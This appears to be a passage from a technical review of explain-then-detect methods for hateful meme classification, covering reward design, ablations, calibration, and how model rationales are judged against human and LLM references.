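At 60%, this term rewards a wrong verdict more than a correct one. The total reward is still higher for a correct verdict, because a correct label separately adds 1.

The entropy reward has the most influence when all the answers in a meme's group are right or all are wrong. Plain GRPO provides no training signal in these cases. The entropy reward favours the rationale that leaves the least uncertainty when the answers are right and the most when they are wrong. Even small differences in reward matter, because GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation.

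The paper is inconsistent about the size of the reward. The text gives the maximum as w, which is 0.2, but the formula for the total multiplies the entropy term by w a second time, which would reduce the maximum to 0.04. An appendix also uses base-2 logarithms for entropy, so a correct verdict at 90% would earn about 0.02 instead of 0.09.

A decisive rationale can leave little doubt about the label without explaining it, as in "This meme is clearly hateful." Mei and colleagues report that rationales with lower entropy tended to get better ratings from the LLM judge (a correlation of −0.78). But the 60 data points come from three runs each of 20 set-ups, ranging from untrained 3B models to fully trained 7B ones, and better models tend to do better on both measures. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the more decisive of two rationales from the same model is the better one.

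In one of the published successes, ExPO-HM correctly labels as hateful a meme that shows dogs with the caption "a group of men". Its rationale is partly that using a dog to represent men is "speciesism", a prejudice against animals. Because the label is right and the verdict may be confident, the rationale could earn the full reward despite that weak argument.

### What each part contributed

Mei and colleagues added the parts one at a time to the 7B model and tested each version on Hateful Memes. The table gives macro-F1 for the yes-or-no verdict and micro-F1, which pools all the categories, for the type of attack.

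| Training | Verdict | Type of attack | Judge's rating | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 74.5 | 61.2 | 5.2 | 0.263 |
| + policy manual | 75.8 | 70.8 | 5.6 | 0.092 |
| + detailed questions first | 78.4 | 74.3 | 5.8 | 0.056 |
| + entropy reward | 81.1 | 75.6 | 6.2 | 0.026 |

The policy manual made the model much better at naming the type of attack but added only 1.3 points to the verdict score. It also removed most of the entropy before any reward targeted it. The other two parts added 2.6 and 2.7 points to the verdict score. The team tested adding the parts in only this order, so the table doesn't show how much the entropy reward would help without the manual.

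The final score also depends on the fine-tuning done before reinforcement learning. Without any, the detailed questions and the entropy reward raised the 7B model from 65.9 to 73.3. Fine-tuning first on yes-or-no labels gave 73.5. Both scores are below the 75.0 from direct detection. Fine-tuning first on detailed labels without the manual gave 78.9, and fine-tuning first on human-written rationales gave 79.2. The human-written rationales had been poor training material by themselves, but they prepared the model for reinforcement learning almost as well as the policy manual did.

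### A lead of nine memes

ExPO-HM scores 81.1 on Hateful Memes, 0.9 points above RA-HMD, the best direct system in the comparison. That gap is about nine of the 1,000 test memes, and each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. ExPO-HM also leads by 1.3 points on MAMI and 0.9 on PrideMM. None of these leads means much alone, but together they make it unlikely that ExPO-HM is clearly worse than RA-HMD. The LLM judge also rated its rationales higher, 6.2 against 5.5, and human raters preferred them to those of plain GRPO. A model can therefore learn to explain first without losing accuracy, which earlier systems had not managed on these benchmarks.

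Mei and colleagues describe ExPO-HM as the first explain-then-detect system to outperform direct detection. Its scores are higher, but the explanations may not be the reason. The direct detector RA-HMD was trained only on the labels "hateful" and "benign", while ExPO-HM was also trained on labels for the type of attack and the target, and on the text of the policy. Either the extra labels or the policy text could improve a classifier that writes no explanations.

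A fair control would give a direct classifier the same manual, the same detailed labels and a similar amount of training, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices include one. Each directly fine-tuned baseline was trained on either yes-or-no labels or detailed labels, and none was trained on the manual. The paper also doesn't report an easier check, prompting the finished ExPO-HM model for a label without a rationale. If it still scored about 81, the rationale would be unnecessary for the verdict.

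The comparison with a model trained using plain GRPO is fairer, because that model also had the detailed labels and the same computing budget. ExPO-HM beat it by 6.6 points on Hateful Memes, 5.5 on MAMI and 5.5 on PrideMM. This is good evidence that the training recipe improves models that explain before giving a verdict.

### Confident mistakes

The entropy reward should make the model unsure when it is wrong. On the Hateful Memes validation set, the 7B ExPO-HM model had an average entropy of 0.019 when its verdict was right and 0.048 when it was wrong. With plain GRPO, the averages were 0.278 and 0.226, so that model was slightly more confident when it was wrong. ExPO-HM was less confident when wrong than when right, as intended, but it was still far more confident in its wrong verdicts than the GRPO model was. A yes-or-no verdict with an entropy of 0.048 has a probability of about 99%,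 well inside the range that the reward penalises.

Mei and colleagues nevertheless report better calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy more closely. They use two measures, and lower is better for both. To compute expected calibration error, they sort verdicts into ten groups by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The Brier score is the average of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label.

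| Model | Calibration error, GRPO → ExPO-HM | Brier score, GRPO → ExPO-HM |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.394 → 0.232 | 0.441 → 0.283 |
| 7B | 0.221 → 0.160 | 0.287 → 0.214 |

The paper highlights a fall in the 3B model's Brier score from 0.590 when untrained to 0.283 with ExPO-HM. That is still worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always giving both labels 50%.

These results are compatible with the low entropy, because a model's Brier score also improves when it makes fewer mistakes. If a model is always completely certain, its Brier score equals its error rate. The paper doesn't name the dataset behind the calibration scores. If it was Hateful Memes, the 7B model's error rate fell by about 0.066 (from roughly 25.5% to 18.9%) and its Brier score fell by 0.073, so nearly all the improvement in Brier score could come from better verdicts. A moderation team that sent only the low-confidence verdicts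 to a person would probably miss many of ExPO-HM's errors.

### A second model that grades the reasoning

Saha and colleagues reward properties of the rationale directly. Their method, CHIL (Compositional Harm Interpretation Learning), starts with a model fine-tuned on labels and continues with GRPO. Each answer has to describe the picture and the text, explain what they mean together, and give a verdict. An answer with a missing part gets −1. The others get

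R = R_out + 0.4 · c · R_res

where R_out is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. R_res is a grade between 0 and 1 from a second model, the verifier, and c is 1 for a correct verdict and 0.25 for a wrong one. Correct answers therefore score between 1 and 1.4, and wrong ones between −1 and −0.9. However well the model argues for a wrong verdict, it can't score above a badly argued correct one.

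The verifier is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small text-only use of a language model. It receives the meme's text and the answer but not the picture, and its prompt tells it not to judge whether the verdict is correct. It gives 0 to 3 points for each of three properties:

- the reasoning connects a specific thing in the picture with specific words in the text
- each step rests on something the answer has already described
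- the verdict follows from the reasoning

Saha and colleagues chose these questions because a small model can answer them from text alone. The banknote meme shows the limits of this approach. The verifier could give a high score to the rationale that read the meme as a message of financial success, because that rationale does connect the printer to the caption, even though it misinterprets the connection. Only R_out would penalize it. The verifier also can't detect when an answer describes something that isn't in the picture.

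### Transfer to other collections

Saha and colleagues trained three open models on each of four meme collections and tested them on the other three. When the models were trained on MuPHI, Harm-C or Harm-P, CHIL beat the label-only model it started from in all 27 comparisons, by an average of 2.5 points of macro-F1. CHIL also raised the share of counterfactual pairs in which a model labelled both memes correctly.

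Training on Hateful Memes had a different result. It raised scores on that collection by an average of 8.9 points, but seven of the nine scores on other collections fell. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, dropped from 66.5 to 49.6 on MuPHI. Saha and colleagues suspect that noisy labels caused the declines. The labels' narrow definition may also contribute, because Hateful Memes records only hate, and a model that fits those labels more closely may be less likely to flag MuPHI's memes about fraud or physical harm.

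The gain on Hateful Memes itself is also partly due to a weak baseline. Most of the gain comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which rose from 60.4 to 78.5. Mei and colleagues got 75.0 from the same model by fine-tuning it on labels alone, though they used a different set of test memes.

All these comparisons are between the full CHIL method and a model trained only on labels. CHIL adds more training, written reasoning and a reward for correct verdicts, as well as the verifier. To isolate the verifier's effect, Saha and colleagues trained each model on MuPHI with and without it. GPT-5.4-mini, which was not used in training, graded the rationales.

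| Model | Grade for explaining the harm (0–3) | Macro-F1 on MuPHI | Macro-F1 on the other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.19 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.10 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | +0.10 | +5.3 | −1.5 |

The verifier slightly improved the graded reasoning of all three models. On 96 test memes, a rise of 0.10 is equivalent to about ten rationales moving up one grade. The verifier made almost no difference to transfer, where runs of the same set-up vary by about 2.3 points (one standard deviation). The two Qwen models had already gained 3.5 and 3.6 points of transfer from GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, so better transfer came mainly from the part of CHIL that does not reward the quality of the reasoning.

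InternVL3-8B doesn't fit the overall result. In this experiment, its average transfer score was 57.7 after label-only training and 53.9 after the full method. In the paper's main results, however, CHIL improved the model's score on every other collection. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The verifier may matter more for accuracy when a model is trained and tested on the same collection. When Saha and colleagues trained and tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Harm-C, it scored 74.2 with labels alone, 55.0 with GRPO using a right-or-wrong reward, and 77.0 with the verifier added. On Harm-P, the scores were 66.0, 61.5 and 67.7. One possible reason is that the verifier can still score answers differently when they all give the same label, which would keep the model learning. But these results are for one model, and the table doesn't report variation between runs, so the 55.0 could come from one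 bad run.

### Rewards for length and wording

Kmainasi and colleagues, who built two systems in 2026, compare the explanation with a reference text. Their model writes private reasoning, then a label, then the explanation that a moderator sees. For supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning with the correct labels in its prompt, and GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations, which human annotators then checked. GRPO followed, with a reward made of several weighted parts. The table shows the weights the team used in March and in June.

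| Part of the reward | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Correct format | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Correct label | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Suitable length of the explanation | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Similarity to the reference explanation | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Minimum length of the reasoning | none | 0.10 |

The team added the last part, a reward for length, because the model had produced empty reasoning. It stops the model from skipping the reasoning, but even filler earns the full amount if it is long enough. The similarity part uses METEOR, a score based mostly on shared words, so an explanation can score well by using the reference's vocabulary.

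In the June experiments, macro-F1 rose at nearly every stage, both on Hateful Memes and on ArMeme, the Arabic collection with four labels.

| Training | Hateful Memes | ArMeme |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and explanations | 75 | 43 |
| + detailed labels | 77 | 51 |
| + GPT-4.1's reasoning | 78 | 54 |
| + GRPO | 80 | 59.7 |
| + GRPO on unlabelled memes | 79 | 61.2 |

In the final stage, the model generates several answers for each unlabelled meme and is rewarded for those that match the majority. This can make the model more consistent, but it also reinforces mistakes that most of the answers share. The stage slightly improved results on ArMeme but slightly worsened them on Hateful Memes, where the unlabelled memes came from other collections. Unless noted, each result comes from a single training run, so differences of one or two points are uncertain.

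On Hateful Memes, the system was 82.0% accurate before that final stage. Kmainasi and colleagues also trained two plain classifiers on labels alone, one of them a Qwen model of the same size, and both were 78.0% accurate. As with ExPO-HM, the explaining system was trained on much more information, including detailed labels and GPT-4.1's reasoning.

On ArMeme, the plain classifiers had higher accuracy, but the system that explains had higher macro-F1, which counts every class equally. About two thirds of the test items are "not propaganda", while "not a meme" and "other" have fewer than 60 each. A model can gain several points of macro-F1 by classifying those rare items well, even if it makes more mistakes overall. A platform that mainly wants to find propaganda would need the scores for the propaganda class.

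The explanations improved less than the verdicts. On Hateful Memes, their METEOR score rose from 0.49 with the team's earlier fine-tuned model to 0.52, but the new model was trained to raise METEOR, which was part of its reward. BERTScore, which compares meaning and was not part of the reward, stayed at 0.78.

### Learning the background before the decision

ProKDA, the system of Xu and colleagues, trains the model on the decision alone after it has learned to explain. In the first stage, the model learns to write the correct label, any group under attack, and the background texts that agents prepared from Wikipedia. In the second, it learns to give only the label. The third stage returns to the training memes for which the model's more likely label still has a probability below a threshold. The best threshold was 0.6 for the 7B model and 0.8 for the 3B model.

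For these memes, Xu and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It minimises

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the correct label and y⁻ the opposite one, π is the probability under the model in training, and π_ref is the probability before this stage. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The penalty falls as the correct label gains probability relative to the wrong one. This method doesn't use a rationale or require a designed reward.

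| Stages | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 60.2 |
| Background only | 68.4 | 74.6 |
| Labels only | 71.1 | 75.2 |
| Background, then labels | 76.0 | 81.8 |
| Labels, then doubtful memes | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| All three | 80.2 | 83.4 |

On Hateful Memes, a 7B model trained only on yes-or-no labels, with extra practice on doubtful memes, reached a macro-F1 of 80.3. That is less than a point below ExPO-HM, and the model used no policy manual or detailed labels and wrote no explanation. With the background stage, ProKDA scored 83.4, 2.3 points above ExPO-HM. It also led by 0.8 points on MAMI and 1.6 on PrideMM. Explaining before deciding is evidently not necessary for the best scores so far on these three collections, though the background stage seems to help.

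ProKDA's explanations improved as well. Three master's students rated the soundness of the 7B model's explanations of hateful memes at 2.1 out of 5 before training, 3.5 after the background stage and 3.7 at the end. The last two stages trained the model only on labels, so the final increase is surprising, but it is small enough to be chance. Most of the improvement came from the background stage, which also made the verdicts more accurate. Explanations and verdicts improved together even though ProKDA gives its label without writing an explanation first.

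## How are rationales judged against human judgement?

Any claim that training improved a model's rationales depends on how researchers graded them. Most researchers compare each rationale with a reference, which is a rationale for the same meme that a person wrote or approved. They may use a formula, another language model or a human rater to make the comparison. Each method misses some things, and the references have faults too.

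### References that people wrote

Hee and colleagues built HatReD to supply such references. It contains 3,304 written reasons for 3,228 memes, all from the hateful part of the Hateful Memes dataset. Some memes have several reasons because they attack several groups. Four native English speakers wrote the reasons, about 800 each. An earlier labelling project had recorded the characteristic each meme attacked, such as nationality, and the type of attack, such as contempt. The annotators received both labels, so they only had to explain why each meme was hateful.

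The reasons follow a template. Each had to name an action, the target and what the meme implies about the target, or start with "use of derogatory terms against". For example, the reason for the meme about Anne Frank and the oven is "Disrespects the jews by downplaying the burning of jews during the holocaust". The reasons range from 5 to 31 words and average 13.6.

Before the main work, the annotators completed four trial rounds in which each wrote reasons for 20 memes, the others rated them from 1 to 5 for fluency and relevance, and the group discussed the weak ones. For 1,200 memes in the finished dataset, the three annotators who had not written the reason rated it. Relevance averaged 4.81, and all three gave the same score in 81.2% of cases. These figures are high, but the four annotators had trained together and were rating each other's work. In a later test that mixed human reasons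 with model-written ones, evaluators gave the human reasons an average of 4.35.

HatReD has no reasons for harmless memes, so it can't be used to test whether a model can explain why a meme is harmless. It also covers some groups thinly. Nationality has only 328 reasons, spread over 34 targets, while religion has 1,188.

In 2025, Mei and colleagues described HatReD as the only open meme dataset with human-written rationales. Rationales take much longer to write than labels, and the writers often have to research the meme first. The work can also distress them, so Hee and colleagues limited how much each annotator did per week and told them to stop if they felt overwhelmed. Facebook's licence is another obstacle, so HatReD contains only the rationales, and anyone who wants the memes has to get them from Facebook. Annotators have since written interpretations of Chinese memes for RIKE (2026),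 so human-written texts are now less rare.

### References that people corrected

It is cheaper to have a model draft a rationale and a person correct it, as Saha and colleagues did for MuPHI. Models wrote a "silver" rationale for each of the 1,630 memes, and two research assistants reviewed 330 of these rationales, half for harmful memes and half for benign ones. They checked the target, the link between picture and text, and the coherence of the argument, and edited whatever was wrong. The reviewed rationales are MuPHI's "gold" rationales.

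Editors probably stay close to the draft they are given. They only have to look for mistakes in a fluent paragraph, without first working out what the meme means as they would if writing from scratch, and a missing point is harder to notice than a false one. MuPHI's rationales are also more than eight times as long as the reasons in HatReD. For example, the gold text for the chopsticks meme discusses "a broader pattern of racist stereotypes", a general point that a person writing from scratch might well have left out.

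The published agreement scores don't show how much the drafts influenced the editors. Saha and colleagues compared the two annotators' edited texts and found a similarity of 0.86 on BERTScore, a measure of shared meaning. But both annotators started from the same draft, so the score would have been 1 if neither had changed a word. GPT-5.4-mini gave the silver rationales more than 9 points out of 10 when it compared them with the gold ones. High scores are to be expected there too, because the gold rationales are edited versions of the silver ones. A better test would be to ask other people to explain some of the same memes without a draft, and then check whether the gold rationales are closer to those explanations or to the models' drafts.

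GPT-4o wrote the references for Kmainasi and colleagues, and people had an even smaller part in these. Human annotators rated them about 4 out of 5 on average. A system with a style similar to GPT-4o's has an advantage when its explanations are compared with such texts.

### Counting shared words

The oldest measures count words that the rationale and the reference have in common. BLEU is based on the share of the rationale's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, that also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. If that sequence has k words, the rationale has m and the reference has n, a common version of the score is

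ROUGE-L = 2k / (m + n)

Suppose the reference for the truck meme that shows a woman is "dehumanizes the women by suggesting that they are kitchen appliances". One model writes the same sentence with "immigrants" in place of "women". This names the wrong victims, but nine of the ten words match in order, so ROUGE-L is 0.90 and BLEU is 0.71. Another model writes "the joke treats a woman as a machine for washing dishes". Its rationale is correct but shares only the word "the" with the reference, so ROUGE-L is 0.10 and BLEU is 0.

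HatReD's template makes this problem worse, because a model gets credit for copying the standard phrases, while the target is usually only a word or two. Hee and colleagues found an example in a meme showing an elderly white man with a caption about the face of terrorism in the United States. They had trained T5, a text-only model, to write reasons from a description of the picture. T5 wrote that the meme "vilifies the muslim by suggesting that they are terrorists". The description mentioned a senior man but not that he was white. When the team added the word "white", T5 wrote the same sentence with "white" in place of "muslim", so the right and wrong explanations differed by one word out of nine.

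### Comparing meanings

BERTScore gives credit for similar words as well as identical ones. A language model converts each word into a vector that depends on the words around it, and the measure then pairs each word in the reference with the most similar word in the rationale:

R = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the vector for word i of the reference, cⱼ is the vector for word j of the rationale, and cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Swapping the reference and the rationale in this calculation gives P, and the final score is usually 2PR/(P + R).

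"Woman" can now match "women", which raises the correct rationale's score in the invented example. But naming the wrong target still barely lowers the score. If "immigrants" and "women" had a similarity of only 0.5 and the other nine words matched perfectly, the score would be 0.95.

Hee and colleagues scored the output of six models automatically and also had people rate it, so the automatic scores can be compared with the human ratings. Where the table gives two names, the first model reads the meme and the second writes the reason.

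| Model | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Relevance, rated by people (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.392 | 0.479 | 3.11 |
| VisualBERT and RoBERTa | 0.391 | 0.474 | 2.93 |
| RoBERTa and RoBERTa | 0.389 | 0.480 | 2.72 |
| RoBERTa and GPT-2 | 0.222 | 0.218 | 2.68 |
| VL-T5 | 0.378 | 0.446 | 2.60 |
| VisualBERT and GPT-2 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 2.28 |

The automatic scores roughly identify the best and worst models but are unreliable for those in between. People rated RoBERTa with GPT-2 slightly above VL-T5, although its BERTScore was less than half of VL-T5's. The top three models scored almost the same on both automatic measures, but their human ratings differed by 0.4 points.

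These models are old and weak, and differences in style can distort the scores of stronger ones even more. Of the nine untrained models that Kmainasi and colleagues tested on Hateful Memes, GPT-4.1 with step-by-step reasoning had the highest macro-F1 but the lowest BERTScore (0.470). Across the nine models, step-by-step reasoning raised macro-F1 on average but lowered BERTScore by about 0.06. The team suggests that it moved the explanations away from the concise style of the references. GPT-4.1's explanations may have been worse, but a low BERTScore doesn't show whether an explanation is bad or just written in a different style. Kmainasi and colleagues treat BERTScore and METEOR only as measures of similarity to the reference, not as evidence that the reasoning is valid or faithful.

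BERTScores from different papers are also hard to compare, because they depend on which language model produces the vectors and whether the researchers rescaled the results.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can match explanations that make the same point in different words, and it can detect when a rationale names the wrong target. Mei and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the HatReD reason, the model's rationale and the model's verdict, and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how well the rationale matched the reason. A 5 or 6 means the rationale captures some key points, and a 7 or 8 means it captures most of them.

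The team repeated the comparison with four other judges. The table gives the average scores for the 7B versions of plain GRPO and ExPO-HM.

| Judge | Plain GRPO | ExPO-HM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.9 | 7.0 |

All five judges rated ExPO-HM highest, by 0.7 to 1.1 points, so its lead doesn't depend on the choice of judge, but the level of its scores does. GPT-5's score for ExPO-HM's rationales corresponds to "satisfactory" on the scale, while Gemma's corresponds to "good". The judges also rank systems differently when their scores are close. GPT-5 rated the fine-tuned 7B model slightly above the untrained one (4.0 to 3.8), while gpt-oss-20b rated it slightly below (3.9 to 4.0).

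The score also partly measures whether the verdict is correct. Every meme in HatReD is hateful, so any rationale that ends in "benign" is wrong, and the judge is shown the verdict. To check whether the prompt's wording mattered, Mei and colleagues also tried a reworded version, which added a rule that a rationale with the wrong verdict could get at most 2 points. The averages hardly changed (5.1 for plain GRPO and 6.3 for ExPO-HM), which suggests that GPT-4o mini already gave wrong verdicts lower scores. Some of ExPO-HM's lead may therefore come from labelling more memes correctly rather than from explaining the same memes better. Comparing the two systems only on memes that both labelled correctly would remove this effect.

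The GPT-4o mini prompt doesn't include the picture, so when a rationale mentions a detail that the short human reason lacks, the judge can't check whether that detail is a good observation or an invention.

A test set that contains only hateful memes, such as HatReD, could also hide a bias in the judge. Developers train language models to avoid offensive content, and a judge with this training might favour rationales that strongly condemn a meme. It would seem accurate on HatReD, where condemnation is always the right conclusion. To detect the bias, researchers need benign memes with reference rationales that explain why the memes are harmless.

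### Grading the parts separately

MuPHI has such memes. Under its rubric, GPT-5.4-mini compares a rationale with the gold text and gives 0 to 3 points each for describing the picture, describing the text, connecting the two, and identifying the mechanism of harm. It also records whether the rationale supports the verdict of the model that wrote it.

On this rubric, the open models succeeded at least 87.5% of the time on the two descriptions, at least 69.8% on connecting picture and text, and 52.1% to 76.0% on the mechanism. Even these figures are generous, because Saha and colleagues counted a score of 2 as a success, which means the rationale has the main point but "misses important specificity".

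Separate grades are more informative than a single score. The rationale that described the banknotes and the idiom correctly but missed the counterfeiting would get high marks for both descriptions and a low one for the mechanism. With a single score, it could get the same middling mark as a rationale that explained the joke correctly but misdescribed the machine.

Saha and colleagues conclude that the models perceive a meme's image and text but fail to combine them. The mechanism scores may be low partly because models wrongly flagged benign memes as harmful. Half of the 96 test memes are benign, and the reference explanation for each is that nothing is wrong with it. A model that finds a racist stereotype in the picture of someone eating with chopsticks over "lunch break" fails on the mechanism, however well it describes the meme. The open models often flagged benign memes, so such failures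 were probably common. The highest and lowest mechanism scores also match differences in classification performance. InternVL3-8B had the highest mechanism score (76.0%) and the highest macro-F1 of the open models with the plain prompt (67.3). Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the lowest mechanism score and a macro-F1 of only 48.8. Separate results for harmful and benign memes would show how often a model missed a connection between image and text.

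### Asking people

People can rate rationales even without a reference rationale. Hee and colleagues had people rate the output of two of their trained models on 50 misogynous memes from MAMI, which has no written reasons. T5's relevance rating fell from 3.11 on HatReD to 1.85, but its fluency rating stayed above 4.5, so the failure would not show in the fluency ratings alone.

Mei and colleagues had crowd workers judge rationales from plain GRPO and ExPO-HM for coherence and helpfulness. Three workers rated each item, with the two systems in random order. All had at least an undergraduate degree and were familiar with meme culture. For coherence, they judged whether the verdict followed from the rationale, and said it did for 96% of plain GRPO's outputs and 100% of ExPO-HM's. They also rated how helpful the rationale was for understanding why the meme was hateful or benign, on a scale from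 0 to 4. Plain GRPO averaged 1.6 and ExPO-HM averaged 2.2.

On this scale, a 2 means "usable only with major edits" and a 3 means usable with light editing, so the better system's average rationale is still some way from being ready for a moderator to send to a user. The raters agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), so confusion about the scale doesn't fully explain the middling average.

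Coherence can be near perfect while helpfulness is mediocre because a coherent rationale only has to support its verdict. "This meme is offensive, therefore it is hateful" is perfectly coherent. Both systems also write the rationale before the verdict, and ExPO-HM's training rewards rationales that leave little doubt about the label. A helpful rationale has to identify the right target and the right attack in the meme. For example, the team's rating form includes a meme that offers transgender people "for sale", using a slur. One rationale describes the word as derogatory and the language as dehumanising. That supports the verdict "hateful", but the rationale never mentions the sale, which is the main point of the human-written reason.

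The raters could see the human-written reason from HatReD. This helps people who don't know the reference behind a meme, but it also means their ratings are not independent of HatReD. If a reason is incomplete, the crowd workers and the LLM judge may both mark down a rationale that goes beyond it.

An average rating can also hide how much rationales vary in quality. Hee and Lee report a mean helpfulness of 3.15 out of 5 for IntMeme's interpretations, but the most common average for a single meme was 5, while 71 of the 150 memes had an average of 3 or less. A moderator would get some excellent explanations and many poor ones, with nothing to tell them apart.

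### Good for systems, weak for single memes

Mei and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between entropy and the judge's score. They calculated it from averages for whole training runs, so it can be strong even if the judge's scores for individual memes are unreliable.

Suppose the judge's score for a single rationale is typically 2.5 points too high or too low. Over the 246 memes in HatReD's test set, most of these errors cancel out, and the average is off by only about 0.16 points (2.5/√246). The one-point gap between plain GRPO and ExPO-HM would then be solid evidence about the two systems. But a moderator who saw that a rationale had scored 6 would know only that it probably deserved between 3.5 and 8.5. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that are all in the same direction, such as those caused by a preference for long rationales.

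Mei and colleagues report that human raters and the judge agree that ExPO-HM improves on plain GRPO. With only two systems to rank, a random ordering would match the raters' half the time. Validating the judge for single memes would require checking whether it and human raters rank many rationales from one system similarly.

Kmainasi and colleagues report agreement of at least 0.93 between human raters and two LLM judges, for reasoning that GPT-4.1 had written as training material. The figure is less impressive than it looks. Their index is

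r = 1 − S²/σ²

where S² is the variance between the raters' scores and σ² is the largest variance possible on the scale, which is 4 for two raters on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose people give one text a 4 and another a 5, while the judge gives the first a 5 and the second a 4. They disagree about which text is better, yet S² is 0.25 for each text and the index is 0.94. When nearly all the scores are 4s and 5s, the index will be high whether or not the judge can tell good reasoning from bad. One of the qualities they rated is "faithfulness", but by this they mean that the reasoning rests on what is visible in the meme, not that it reflects what produced a verdict.

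### Whose judgement?

A reference records how particular people understood a meme, and others may understand it differently. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) measured such differences for labels in *Multi3Hate*. They prepared 300 memes in five languages and asked people from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China whether each one was hateful. Pairs of countries agreed on 74% of the memes on average, but the United States and India agreed on only 67%. The multimodal models tested matched the American labels best, even when the meme and the prompt were in another country's language.

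Agreement on reasons is probably lower still, since two people can agree that a meme is hateful but disagree about whom it attacks. If LLM judges share the American leaning of those models, they could also mark down explanations that readers elsewhere would find accurate. Researchers could test this with a set of references from several countries.

Readers could reasonably disagree with the reference explanation for one meme in the Arabic collection ArMeme. A young man in an American-flag headscarf tells his father that he is officially coming, and the father, in traditional Arab dress, answers that everyone is waiting for him. The reference labels this propaganda on the grounds that the mixture of Western and Arab symbols manipulates cultural identity and family feeling. One version of the model that Kmainasi and colleagues trained described the meme as a light-hearted joke about someone's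 return. They count that as an error, and the next version's switch to "propaganda" as a correction.

Other failures clearly come from a lack of knowledge. In a meme comparing the costs of private and public schools, an earlier version of the same model misread the Arabic word for "private" as the name "Al Ahly" and based a theory about criticism of the government on that mistake. Any reader of Arabic could reject this explanation, but a rater who relied on the same model's English translation might miss the error.

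These papers describe their raters mainly by language, education and familiarity with memes, not by whether they belong to the groups the memes attack. Someone who often encounters a slur or a coded insult may recognise it faster than a student using a search engine, and may also disagree about how serious it is. Saha and colleagues avoided part of the problem by having annotators flag memes whose harm depended on a particular culture. This makes MuPHI's references more consistent, but moderators from other cultures most need explanations for those memes.

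For disputed memes, a dataset could store several reasons from people with different backgrounds, and researchers could report how well a rationale matches each reason. A rationale that matches only one group's reading would then get a mixed result, whereas with a single reference it gets full marks or none, depending on who wrote the reference.

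## Does the rationale show what produced the verdict?

Human raters and LLM judges can tell whether a rationale is right about a meme, but not whether it is faithful to what produced the verdict. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the meme, the rationale or the prompt and checking whether the label changes.

Some papers use "faithfulness" in a different sense. *Journey Before Destination* (2025), for example, measures "visual faithfulness", which is whether each step of a model's written reasoning matches the picture. A rationale can match the picture in every detail and still be wrong about why the model chose the label.

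### What a faithful rationale would be

If a model outputs the label first and the rationale second, the rationale can't have caused the label, but it can still describe the cause correctly. If the woman in the truck meme moved the model towards "hateful" and the rationale mentions her, the rationale is faithful on that point. The explanations that moderators see from the systems of Kmainasi and colleagues also come after the label.

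In explain-then-detect, the rationale comes first, so it can be a cause. Saha and colleagues write the process as

P(r, y | I, T) = P(r | I, T) · P(y | I, T, r)

where I is the picture, T the text, r the rationale and y the verdict. The last factor depends on the rationale, but it also depends on the picture and the text. A model that has learned to associate the word "dishwasher" with misogyny could therefore output "harmful" whatever its rationale contains. The same association could also shape the rationale, since a model that leans towards "harmful" will tend to write a case for it. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, point out that a hidden factor of this kind can influence both the reasoning and the answer.

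ExplainHM instead prepares one argument for each label. A separate trained judge picks the label, and the user sees the argument for that label. This selection rule guarantees that the text supports the verdict. If a coin toss replaced the judge, the user would still get a fluent argument for whichever label came up, and a reader who saw only the label and the argument couldn't tell that anything had changed.

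The judge reads the displayed argument, so that argument may have influenced the verdict, but it also reads features of the picture and the opposing argument, which the user never sees. The judge that Lin and colleagues trained without any arguments was only two points less accurate on Hateful Memes than the full system, so a judge can get most of these labels right without them. But that judge may have learned to rely on other things, so the comparison doesn't show what the original judge used. A more direct test would be to give the original judge, without retraining it, arguments written for a different meme and count how many labels change.

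### Cutting or corrupting the rationale

Agarwal and colleagues describe two tests from 2023. In early answering, the researcher cuts the rationale off partway and asks the model for the label. In the other, the researcher inserts mistakes into the rationale and checks whether the label changes.

Suppose a model writes four-sentence rationales for 100 memes. A researcher asks for the label after zero, one, two, three and four sentences, and it matches the final label for 92, 94, 97, 99 and 100 of the memes. The model would have given 92 of its final labels without writing anything, so the text could have made little difference. The usual score is the area above the curve of matching labels against sentences written, which here is 3.5% of the maximum. If the counts were 50, 55, 70, 90 and 100, the area would be 27.5%, and the labels would depend much more on the text.

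The researcher could corrupt the rationale for the truck meme by replacing "the picture shows a woman" with "the picture shows a kitchen appliance". If the model still outputs "hateful", the sentence about the woman did not affect the label, at least in its written form.

Neither test works on a rationale that comes after the label. Even for explain-then-detect, the results are easy to over-interpret. A model might recognise the insult immediately and then describe it correctly, so cutting the rationale would not change the label even though the rationale is accurate. If the label does change, the model used the rationale, but it may also have used something the rationale leaves out. Balasubramanian and colleagues add that a model may behave unusually when it continues from edited reasoning.

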